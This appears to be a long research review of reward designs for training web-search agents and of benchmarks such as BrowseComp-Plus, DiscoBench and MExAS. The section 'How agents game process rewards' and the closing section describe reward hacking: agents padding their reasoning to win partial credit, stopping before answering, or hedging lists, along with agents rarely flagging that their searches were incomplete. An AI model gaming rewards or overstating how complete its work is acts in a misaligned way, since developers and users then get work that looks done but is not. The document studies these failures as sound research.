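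The training also improved written research reports. On DeepResearch Bench, where a Gemini model grades long reports on PhD-level tasks, the larger agent scored 37.5 after imitation, 39.3 after GRPO and 42.0 after C-GRPO, compared with 46.5 for OpenAI's own research agent. The grades cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, but not whether the citations are sound, so the gains don't show that the reports were better supported. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains agents to write such reports, concludes that credit for individual steps guides evidence gathering, while a reward for the outcome keeps it useful for the final report.

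### Why C-GRPO gives wrong answers nothing

Zhang, Lv and colleagues retrained the smaller model with parts of the method changed. The averages below cover the four benchmarks at 128k tokens.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| Answer only (α = 0) | 28.7 |
| α = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| α = 0.3 (standard) | 36.6 |
| α = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Standard, without the naming step | 34.3 |
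| Standard, without the chain | 31.9 |
| Standard, with evidence also rewarded in wrong attempts | 27.1 |

Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score by about four points. The team attributes this to a heavy weight on evidence distracting the model from finding the right answer. Even at 0.5, the agent did better than with no evidence reward. The peak at 0.3 is so sharp that luck in individual training runs probably contributed to it. The researchers also compared the weights on the same benchmarks they use for their main results. The larger model also improved with a weight of 0.3, which is better evidence that the reward helps.

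Removing the chain lowered the score by 4.7 points. According to Zhang, Lv and colleagues, agents without it learned to find names that satisfied isolated facts but were unrelated to the answer.

Rewarding evidence in wrong attempts hurt performance most, leaving the agent below the model it started from. The arithmetic of GRPO explains why. Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail. One links six facts to a wrong answer, another links three, and six run out of space. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.15 and six zeros, which become advantages of about +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54. The best-supported wrong answer is reinforced more strongly than the right answers in the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeeded and each received +1.73. Training reinforces the wrong answer along with the evidence. Such groups are most common at the start of training, when the agent rarely succeeds and often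 runs over its limit.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, had argued for the opposite choice. Their method, E-GRPO, gives partial credit to wrong attempts so that the agent can learn from near misses. The attempt that found Quill but misread the shipping register is one such near miss.

E-GRPO uses the names that the question writer's software hid while building the question. It counts how many of them appear word for word in the agent's reasoning, and divides by the highest count in the group to get a match rate *m*. The reward is

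*R* = 1 if the answer is right
*R* = 0.3*m* if it is wrong
*R* = 0 if the attempt breaks the format or runs over the limit

Zhao, Li and colleagues first checked that correct attempts mention more of the hidden names than wrong ones. They sampled eight attempts per question from an existing agent. The correct attempts mentioned more of the names on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487.

In its developers' tests, E-GRPO beat GRPO on all four benchmarks that Zhang, Lv and colleagues later used. A 7-billion-parameter agent scored 9.3% on BrowseComp with E-GRPO, up from 6.3% with GRPO, and 36.9% on GAIA, up from 33.0%. For a 30-billion-parameter agent, the gains were between 0.6 and 1.4 points, too small to mean much. Both agents made fewer tool calls than their GRPO counterparts.

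Zhang, Lv and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored 13.1% on BrowseComp at 64k tokens when trained with E-GRPO, compared with 16.0% when trained with GRPO. On BrowseComp-ZH, it scored 17.1% with E-GRPO and 24.1% with GRPO. E-GRPO did slightly better than GRPO on the other two benchmarks, so partial credit didn't always hurt performance.

E-GRPO rewards a wrong attempt for finding names that are on the path to the correct answer. CaRR, when applied to a wrong attempt, rewards a cited chain that ends in that attempt's wrong answer, which encourages the agent to argue well for that answer. This may be why the altered C-GRPO fell below GRPO on all four benchmarks and E-GRPO didn't. E-GRPO also excludes attempts that run over the limit from the update, after training on them led to collapse in preliminary runs.

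Another approach keeps the penalty for a wrong answer but distributes it more fairly across the agent's steps. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, collected about five short pieces of evidence for each training question. After a failed attempt, they calculate how likely the model is to write each step when it is shown that evidence and when it isn't. Steps that the evidence makes more likely get a smaller penalty, and steps that it makes less likely get a larger one. The method doesn't change the advantage given to right answers.

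This raised an 8-billion-parameter agent from 13.6% to 15.7% on BrowseComp, where it averaged 39 turns per question, and from 47.3% to 49.3% on GAIA. A more obvious method, training the agent to imitate a version of itself that had seen the evidence, did worse than GRPO. The version that had seen the evidence needed only 3.5 turns, compared with 17.7 for the ordinary one, and the agent copied its short searches without having the evidence.

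### How agents game process rewards

An agent can game an answer-only reward only through its final answer, but each thing a process reward scores gives it another way to earn credit without doing the task. Agents trained without CaRR's chain, for example, collected unrelated facts. When Zhao, Li and colleagues tried using a language model to match names, their agent padded its reasoning with phrases that sounded relevant but contained none of the right names, and the model gave it partial credit. They switched to exact text matching, which gives credit only if the agent writes the name.

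They also did not count names that appeared only in the search results. Agents often retrieved a page with the right name and failed to notice it, so counting those names would reward lucky retrieval. CaRR similarly limits citations to 20 pages, which stops an agent from citing every page it opened.

Agents can also collect evidence and never answer. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found this in video-editing agents. When the process reward had a fixed weight, the agents kept calling tools late in training but often stopped before giving a result. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training helped, because the agents kept what they had learned from the process reward but then had to finish the task to earn a reward. Zhao, Li and colleagues tried a similar schedule with E-GRPO and found no clear difference,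 perhaps because its partial credit was already small and required a finished attempt.

Even a sensible measure of progress rewards some failures. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards each step for the information it adds about the right answer. Over 3,972 attempts, the total reward averaged 4.06 for right answers, 2.97 for attempts that broke the required format, and 2.10 for well-formed wrong answers. C-GRPO avoids this by rewarding evidence only when the answer is right, but the agent then learns nothing from questions it always fails.

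### Three ways to credit each step

C-GRPO evaluates the whole search but still gives each attempt a single score. Other methods try to credit individual steps. Zhao, Ding and colleagues include three of these in their controlled comparison, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO.

GiGPO, from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), finds points where different attempts reached the same situation and compares what they did next. In the paper's example, many attempts on a shopping site reach the same page of results. Choosing the right item there ranks above choosing another item, which ranks above clicking to the next page. Search histories rarely match exactly, so Zhao, Ding and colleagues grouped situations with similar text.

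A step's reward is the final reward, discounted for each later step in the attempt. Suppose that in each of three attempts the agent has just read the herbarium note that names Varnholt, and that each later step multiplies the reward by 0.9.

| What happened next | Step reward | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after two more steps | 0.81 | +0.91 |
| Right answer after four more steps | 0.66 | +0.48 |
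| Wrong answer | 0 | −1.39 |

GiGPO adds a multiple of this step advantage to the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt. The discount rewards agents for finishing sooner. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that the credit disappears when every attempt fails, because there are no successes to compare with.

IGPO scores a step by how much it raises the model's own probability of writing the reference answer:

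gain = log(probability after the step) − log(probability before it)

If reading the obituary raises the probability of "Grey Petrel" from 0.01 to 0.02, and reading the shipping register raises it from 0.02 to 0.40, the gains in log probability are 0.69 and 3.00. IGPO scores the last turn by F1. It normalizes the gains and the F1 scores separately, then credits each turn with its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. An agent can therefore earn credit for its searches even when its final answer scores poorly.

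Tree-GRPO, from *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), creates comparable situations on purpose. It picks a point partway through an existing attempt and has the model continue from there again. If one continuation looks up Quill's fleet and succeeds while another looks up ships in Tarnvik and fails, their shared beginning can't explain the difference. The method calculates one advantage by comparing each attempt with others that share its beginning and another by comparing it with the whole group, then adds the two. Sharing beginnings also saves tool calls.

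### The controlled comparison

Zhao, Ding and colleagues ran the main comparison on their completed copy of Wikipedia and allowed four searches per question. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over five question sets. The second column gives the format of the model's queries.

| Model | Format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
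| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | Search-R1 | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Search-R1 | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | Search-R1 | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

The answer-only reward leads in three of the five settings, but its average over all five is 44.4, the same as GiGPO's, so GiGPO's extra machinery gained nothing overall. Tree-GRPO and IGPO did worse, averaging 42.6 and 38.7.

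IGPO's results vary most. Zhao, Ding and colleagues think the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, estimates probabilities too poorly to measure what a search has contributed. The agent built on that model ended up making exactly one search per question.

The training settings matter about as much as the reward. Doubling the batch size for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with the Search-R1 format raised the answer-only score from 39.60 to 44.93 and moved that reward from third place to first. For Qwen3 8B with the Hermes format, the answer-only reward came first at all five batch sizes tested, so that result is more reliable.

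The earlier figures on query quality come from 2,000 questions with labelled evidence. The table gives the full results for the four Qwen3 agents trained with the Hermes format. Recall is the share of supporting documents that a query retrieved. The untrained model wrote its queries from each agent's search history.

| Training | Recall, untrained model | Recall, trained agent | Searches | Exact match |
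|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.73% | 37.23% | 2.00 | 63.98% |
| GiGPO | 40.00% | 49.58% | 1.67 | 63.50% |
| IGPO | 43.62% | 43.09% | 3.00 | 66.08% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.55% | 39.76% | 2.05 | 59.50% |

The GiGPO and Search-R1 agents answered almost the same share of questions correctly, despite the gap in recall. GiGPO's agent searched less, as its discount encourages, and Search-R1's agent made up for weaker queries by varying them more. IGPO's agent had the highest accuracy even though its queries did not improve, apparently because it searched three times.

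The recall figures describe single queries, not whole searches. A query can find the one missing document it was aimed at and still retrieve only half of the evidence for a two-document question. Recall may therefore understate how well an agent searches if it splits its search into narrow queries. But if better queries don't produce more right answers, an exact-match benchmark gives developers no reason to prefer them.

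### A critic that marks each search

In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used similar questions and the same limit of four searches, but found that step-level credit helped. After each attempt, a second language model, the critic, reads the whole trajectory and the reference answer, and marks each search as good or bad. The critic doesn't change during training. Its task is easier than the agent's because it is given the answer and judges the searches after seeing how they turned out.

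The good searches in an attempt share a credit of 1 equally. Each search's final advantage is a quarter of its share plus three quarters of the attempt's ordinary advantage. For example, an attempt might have two good searches and one bad one. If it is one of the six failures in a group of eight, its ordinary advantage is −0.58, so the good searches get about −0.31 and the bad one gets about −0.43. If it is one of the two successes, the good searches get about +1.42 and the bad one gets about +1.30. The critic changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. When every attempt in a group fails equally, the ordinary advantage is zero, but the good searches still get a small positive advantage.

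The critic raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's average exact match on four multi-hop question sets from 35.3% to 38.4%. When the critic couldn't see the reference answer, the average was 36.6%. For a 3-billion-parameter agent, the critic raised the average from 31.0% to 34.3%, and a larger, 30-billion-parameter critic raised it to 36.5%. With the larger critic, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 37.7%, slightly lower than with the smaller one.

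Part of the gain comes from more stable training. The answer-only run collapsed after about 400 of its planned 800 steps, and the researchers report results from the last checkpoint before a collapse. The critic let training continue. Other ways of preventing collapse might give a developer some of the same benefit.

The critic is also less reliable than CaRR's judge. Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared several critics with human marks on 20 trajectories. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human marks about 80% of the time, and smaller models did worse. An answer-only reward in effect gives every search the mark of the final answer, and this method matched the human marks least often. Deciding whether a search was useful is probably harder than deciding whether a page supports a stated fact, which CaRR's judge got right 95.1% of the time.

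### Why the results differ

The positive results for C-GRPO and the mixed results in the controlled comparison come from studies with different tasks, budgets and rewards, so they don't directly contradict each other.

The questions in the controlled comparison usually took about two searches. With so few searches to credit, a single score for the whole attempt loses little information. BrowseComp attempts can take 40 turns or more, and an agent that learned a shortcut on easier questions has many more clues to get wrong there. C-GRPO's advantage was largest where the agent could search the longest.

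The controlled study's data on search budgets also support this. Zhao, Ding and colleagues retrained Qwen3 8B with higher budgets and tested it under the same budgets.

| Searches allowed | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 |
| 8 | 44.29 | 43.39 | 45.18 |
| 16 | 37.87 | 44.96 | 42.21 |
| 32 | 43.25 | 42.29 | 44.89 |

The answer-only reward scored best only at the limit of four searches. At the higher limits, at least one step-level method beat it. Most of these gaps are small, and the drop to 37.87 may be one unlucky run, so the table is weak evidence that step-level credit becomes more useful as searches get longer. It is stronger evidence that "best in three of five settings" depends on a short search. All three methods did worse when trained with more than four searches, probably because these questions rarely need that many.

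Differences in search length can't fully explain the results. CriticSearch and a study by Huang, Hou and colleagues, which rewarded queries that retrieved new labelled passages, both improved on answer-only training with at most four searches. Both used judgments of the search itself, whereas GiGPO and Tree-GRPO derive credit for each step from the final answers of other attempts. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) also distinguishes credit derived from outcomes from credit based on judging the step.

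Under GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, an agent that guesses where the botanist taught still gets credit for the guess if it names the right ship. GiGPO's discount even gives a quick guess more credit than a careful check. IGPO measures whether a search made the right answer more likely, but not whether the agent cited a page that supports it. The controlled comparison shows that redistributing credit for the answer isn't reliably better than sharing it equally, but it doesn't test a reward that checks the evidence.

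*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason why outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of individual search steps. In mathematics, an incorrect solution usually contains an identifiable wrong step. A search agent, however, can fail because it never ran a necessary search or stopped with too little evidence, and then no step in the record is plainly wrong.

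The evidence for C-GRPO has its own weakness because it comes from the people who designed the method, as do the results for E-GRPO and CriticSearch. Zhao, Ding and colleagues, by contrast, had no method of their own to promote. A fair test would train C-GRPO, GiGPO and an answer-only agent on the same long web searches, with several runs of each, but that would be expensive. Zhao, Ding and colleagues ran all of their roughly 100 experiments on a local copy of Wikipedia because they couldn't afford the search fees for the live web.

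## Benchmarks that score evidence, checkpoints or complete lists

A benchmark needs to store only "Grey Petrel" to mark the moss question. Scoring the evidence as well requires a list of the pages that support each clue, and a fixed collection of documents so that every agent can reach those pages. Scoring a clarifying question requires a record of what is unclear and someone to reply. Scoring a complete list requires a decision about every document that might belong on it.

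### Evidence pages in BrowseComp-Plus

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages supporting each clue. The model supplied no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the software failed to download at least one page for another 137. Fourteen students checked the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue and, when evidence was missing, searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They kept 830 questions after more than 400 hours of work. The dropped questions are probably harder than average, because evidence for many of them was hard to find even when the answer was known.

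The finished collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence pages, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 misleading pages. To find the misleading pages, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then collected Google's results for them. For the moss question, the misleading pages might be about other mosses and other schools founded by shipowners.

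The labels allow separate scores for retrieval, citation and the answer. The table shows four 2025 models using the same search engine. Calibration error measures the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Correct answers | Evidence pages retrieved | Cited pages that are evidence | Evidence pages cited | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 83.4% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
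| o3 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 91.8% | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 50.8% | 58.9% | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 58.5% | 28.2% | 54.7% |

Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 differ by only six correct answers, so they look nearly equal when only the answers are scored. But Opus 4 retrieved and cited much more of the evidence, and its stated confidence predicted far better whether its answers were right.

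A fixed collection also lets researchers change only the search engine. Replacing this engine, which matches by meaning, with an older one that matches keywords lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 70.1% to 55.9%. When GPT-4.1 was given all the evidence pages directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. It could therefore work out most of the answers from the evidence but couldn't find enough of it by searching.

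The evidence labels are incomplete, however. Chen and colleagues added millions of other web pages, making the collection nearly a hundred times larger. With the original questions as queries, the share of evidence pages in the top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new pages may have been useful, but they all counted as irrelevant because nobody had labelled them. *CORE* (2026) describes another version that keeps a BrowseComp-Plus question only if a web collection assembled independently of the questions supports every step.

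Later work shows that stronger agents with similar accuracy can still differ in how much evidence they cover. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), one agent scored 69.4% on BrowseComp-Plus with 57.2% evidence coverage, while another scored 67.2% with 46.6% coverage.

### Replaying an agent's own wrong answers

Retrieval scores don't show whether an agent would have succeeded with better evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this by controlling what the agent saw. They first recorded wrong answers that models gave to BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching. They then ran each search with and without that wrong answer in the conversation, presented as the assistant's earlier guess.

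The main search experiment used Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, open models with 35 and 30 billion parameters, on about 25 questions each. In one version, the agent searched normally. In another, the software put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. In a third, it added a decisive passage to the agent's instructions, and in a fourth, a neutral one. The table shows how many percentage points the decisive passage added to accuracy, averaged over runs with and without the earlier guess.

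| Decisive passage compared with | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search | +57.1 | +26.0 |
| Answer page listed first | +34.7 | +18.0 |
| Neutral passage | +51.0 | +22.4 |

Listing the page first helped less because the agents often didn't open it. Even with the page at the top, they opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts.

Nemotron completed 51 attempts with the decisive passage in front of it. An answer-only score would record 21 right answers and 30 failures. The failures had very different causes:

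- In 19, the agent searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then wrote nothing, even when asked for a final answer.
- In six, the scorer couldn't read an answer. Four of these contained the right answer in bold type, which the scorer didn't accept.
- In five, the agent gave a readable answer that wasn't correct.

Nemotron was right in 93 of 104 attempts in a companion test that simply gave it the same decisive passages. Its main problem in the search experiment was therefore finishing, which a better search engine would not fix. The exact rates are uncertain because these are small samples of selected questions, with one attempt in each condition.

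Retrieval scores can also mislead developers, because retrieval can improve without a clear gain in accuracy. In a separate experiment on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages retrieved by 8.6 points, but the estimated gain in accuracy was only 0.5 points, with a 95% range from −5.0 to 6.0.

Pagadala and colleagues also removed search and supplied the same passages, including one with the correct answer, whether or not the conversation contained the wrong answer. When the assistant had confidently stated the wrong answer earlier, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Nemotron mostly repeated the wrong answer, while gpt-oss more often abstained, perhaps partly because it was asked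 to confirm a claim it couldn't support. Exact match would score both responses as incorrect.

The same kind of hidden difference appears in a much larger set of BrowseComp failures. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) examined 335 questions that a team of GPT-5 agents got wrong. Half of the failures were confident wrong answers, and in 64% of those the reference answer appeared in the trajectory. This suggests that many failures came after retrieval, though the agents may not have had enough evidence to choose the reference answer.

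### DiscoBench and clarifying questions

In the moss question, "Quill's largest ship" could mean the longest or the heaviest. If these are different ships, a careful agent might ask which the user meant. BrowseComp can't reward this because its questions are supposed to have one answer, no user is there to reply, and a clarifying question doesn't match the reference answer. If the two meanings are equally likely, guessing scores 0.5 on average, while stopping to ask scores zero.

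*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which adds a simulated user. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, are multi-hop questions divided into checkpoints, each with its own intermediate answer. At each checkpoint the agent can search, ask the user a question or answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash plays the user and reveals a stored clue, such as "I mean the longest", when the agent asks a useful question.

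Tao and colleagues created the ambiguity by replacing a distinguishing detail with one that several candidates share. The tasks contain 463 ambiguous points of four kinds:

- several people, places or things fit the description
- the answer depends on the date or version
- the question doesn't say how to rank the candidates
- the question contains a factual error

Without a warning about ambiguity, the best model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 43.1% of tasks and passed 63.6% of checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.8% and passed 57.0%. Checkpoint scores show that these agents often did much of a task correctly before failing and, unlike a final answer, show where an agent went wrong.

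Most models asked good questions but too few. Doubao asked 0.84 times per task on average, although a task had about 2.2 ambiguous points. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 times per task. Its questions were accurate 94.7% of the time, which would have ranked it first on question quality alone, but it completed only 12.3% of tasks.

Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity raised average task accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Their F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose much more, from 45.3% to 64.9%. Evidently, agents could notice an ambiguity and still fail to complete the rest of the search.

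The Decoder's article on the benchmark, *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, reports that agents that searched and then asked succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Agents may search longer at harder checkpoints, so the lower rate doesn't show that extra searching made the guesses worse. Part of the advantage of asking also comes from the benchmark's design, since the stored clue exists to resolve the ambiguity. Still, removing the ambiguity from the questions raised accuracy by 26.8 to 40.2 points, depending on the model, so the unclear wording caused a large part of the difficulty.

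### Complete lists and partial searches

Some tasks have many right answers, and the user needs all of them, as when a lawyer looks for every relevant case. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tests this kind of search in 10 document collections covering fact-checking, programming, law and medicine.

The score is again F1, but precision and recall are calculated over list items instead of words. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 64.4%. On a single list, an agent could get that score by finding 47.5% of the items with no mistakes, or by finding 64.4% of them with 64.4% precision. Those two lists suit different uses, so precision and recall should be reported with F1.

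Wolfson also found that agents running in OpenAI's Codex software rarely said that their results might be incomplete, even after reviewing less than half of a collection. An agent doesn't always need to open every document, because a good search can rule many out. But no agent came close to a perfect score, so a warning would often have been justified. Single-answer benchmarks don't test for this, because once the agent finds the ship, the number of unread documents doesn't matter.

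Scoring a list requires knowing what belongs on it. The dataset page for CogComp's *MExAS* lists 494,000 rows of text, with a field that links each row to the questions it answers. Its ten collections range from about 4,700 to 291,000 rows. Several share names with existing labelled datasets, such as CUAD for contracts, and reusing those labels probably saved much of the work. On the live web, nobody could check every page, and a correct item missing from the stored list would count as an error.

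Other benchmarks also require several results. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 tasks that require agents to combine results from different sources and remove duplicates. WideSearch has 200 tasks in which the agent must produce a table. Under its strict score, one wrong cell fails the whole table. If an agent had an independent 99% chance of getting each cell right, it would complete a 100-cell table correctly only 37% of the time. OpenRouter, which ran WideSearch in August 2026, therefore also reports F1 for individual items, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.0%.

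### The costs of richer scoring

Detailed labels take time that could have gone into writing more questions. DiscoBench needed an expert instructor, six annotators and two quality inspectors for its 211 tasks. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score near 43% is about 3.4 points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank its top three models, which scored 43.1%, 40.8% and 39.8%.

For the same number of tokens, testing agents on more questions gives a more precise comparison than repeating each question. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Kong, 2026) compared ways to use about 34 million tokens to test agents on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Using more questions gave a standard error 12.6% lower than running three searches per question, and 33% lower than generating five answers from the same search. Reducing the randomness of the model's wording cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%,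 but it hardly changed the precision of the comparison, which also depends on how representative the questions are.

These benchmarks differ in how much work scoring takes. Once people have labelled the pages, software can score retrieval and citations in BrowseComp-Plus by comparing document identifiers. DiscoBench needs a judgement at every checkpoint and a model to play the user, and its agents search the live web. A change in the search results, the simulated user or the judge could therefore change the score. BrowseComp-Plus avoids changes in the search results, but leaked or remembered answers can still affect its scores.

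Planted targets can make thoroughness easier to test. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) uses a hash, a number computed from an item's text, to choose a few targets in a large set. Agents and search engines can't predict which items qualify, so the agent has to go through the set. The paper reports that 16 or more targets distinguish agents as well as a complete list does. This method tests whether an agent keeps going, but not whether it can make judgments such as whether a legal case is relevant.

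### What agents would learn from each score

These benchmarks tested agents and didn't train them, but the scoring rules suggest what would happen if developers used them as rewards.

Rewarding evidence retrieval should improve queries, as it did when Huang and colleagues rewarded searches that found new supporting passages. But a score based only on recall never falls when an agent retrieves another page, so the best policy is to keep searching until the limit, much as cover match rewards listing every candidate. Rewarding citation precision would discourage indiscriminate citing, but an agent could score well by citing only one page it is confident supports the answer. Even if both recall and precision were rewarded, training on BrowseComp-Plus could teach an agent to prefer the pages that the benchmark's annotators happened to label.

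Training on DiscoBench should teach agents to ask when the search leaves several candidates. If only the final answer counts, though, asking carries no penalty, and an agent could ask at every checkpoint in case the simulated user can offer a clue. Real users would tire of this, and often they wouldn't know the answer. A fixed penalty per question could teach agents to stop asking, just as a fixed search penalty taught Tang and colleagues' agent to stop searching.

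Training on complete lists should teach agents to keep searching after the first good result. But F1 rewards hedging with extra items, just as it rewards hedging with extra words. An agent that expects a score of 64.4% gains by adding any item with more than about a 32% chance of being right, including some that are probably wrong. An all-or-nothing score removes this incentive but gives no credit for an almost complete list.

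Under F1, agents also get no credit for admitting that a search was partial. A small reward for such a warning would probably teach them to attach one to every list, including complete ones. Agents could instead estimate how much of the collection they had checked and be scored on how well the estimate matched the search record, which would be harder to exploit.
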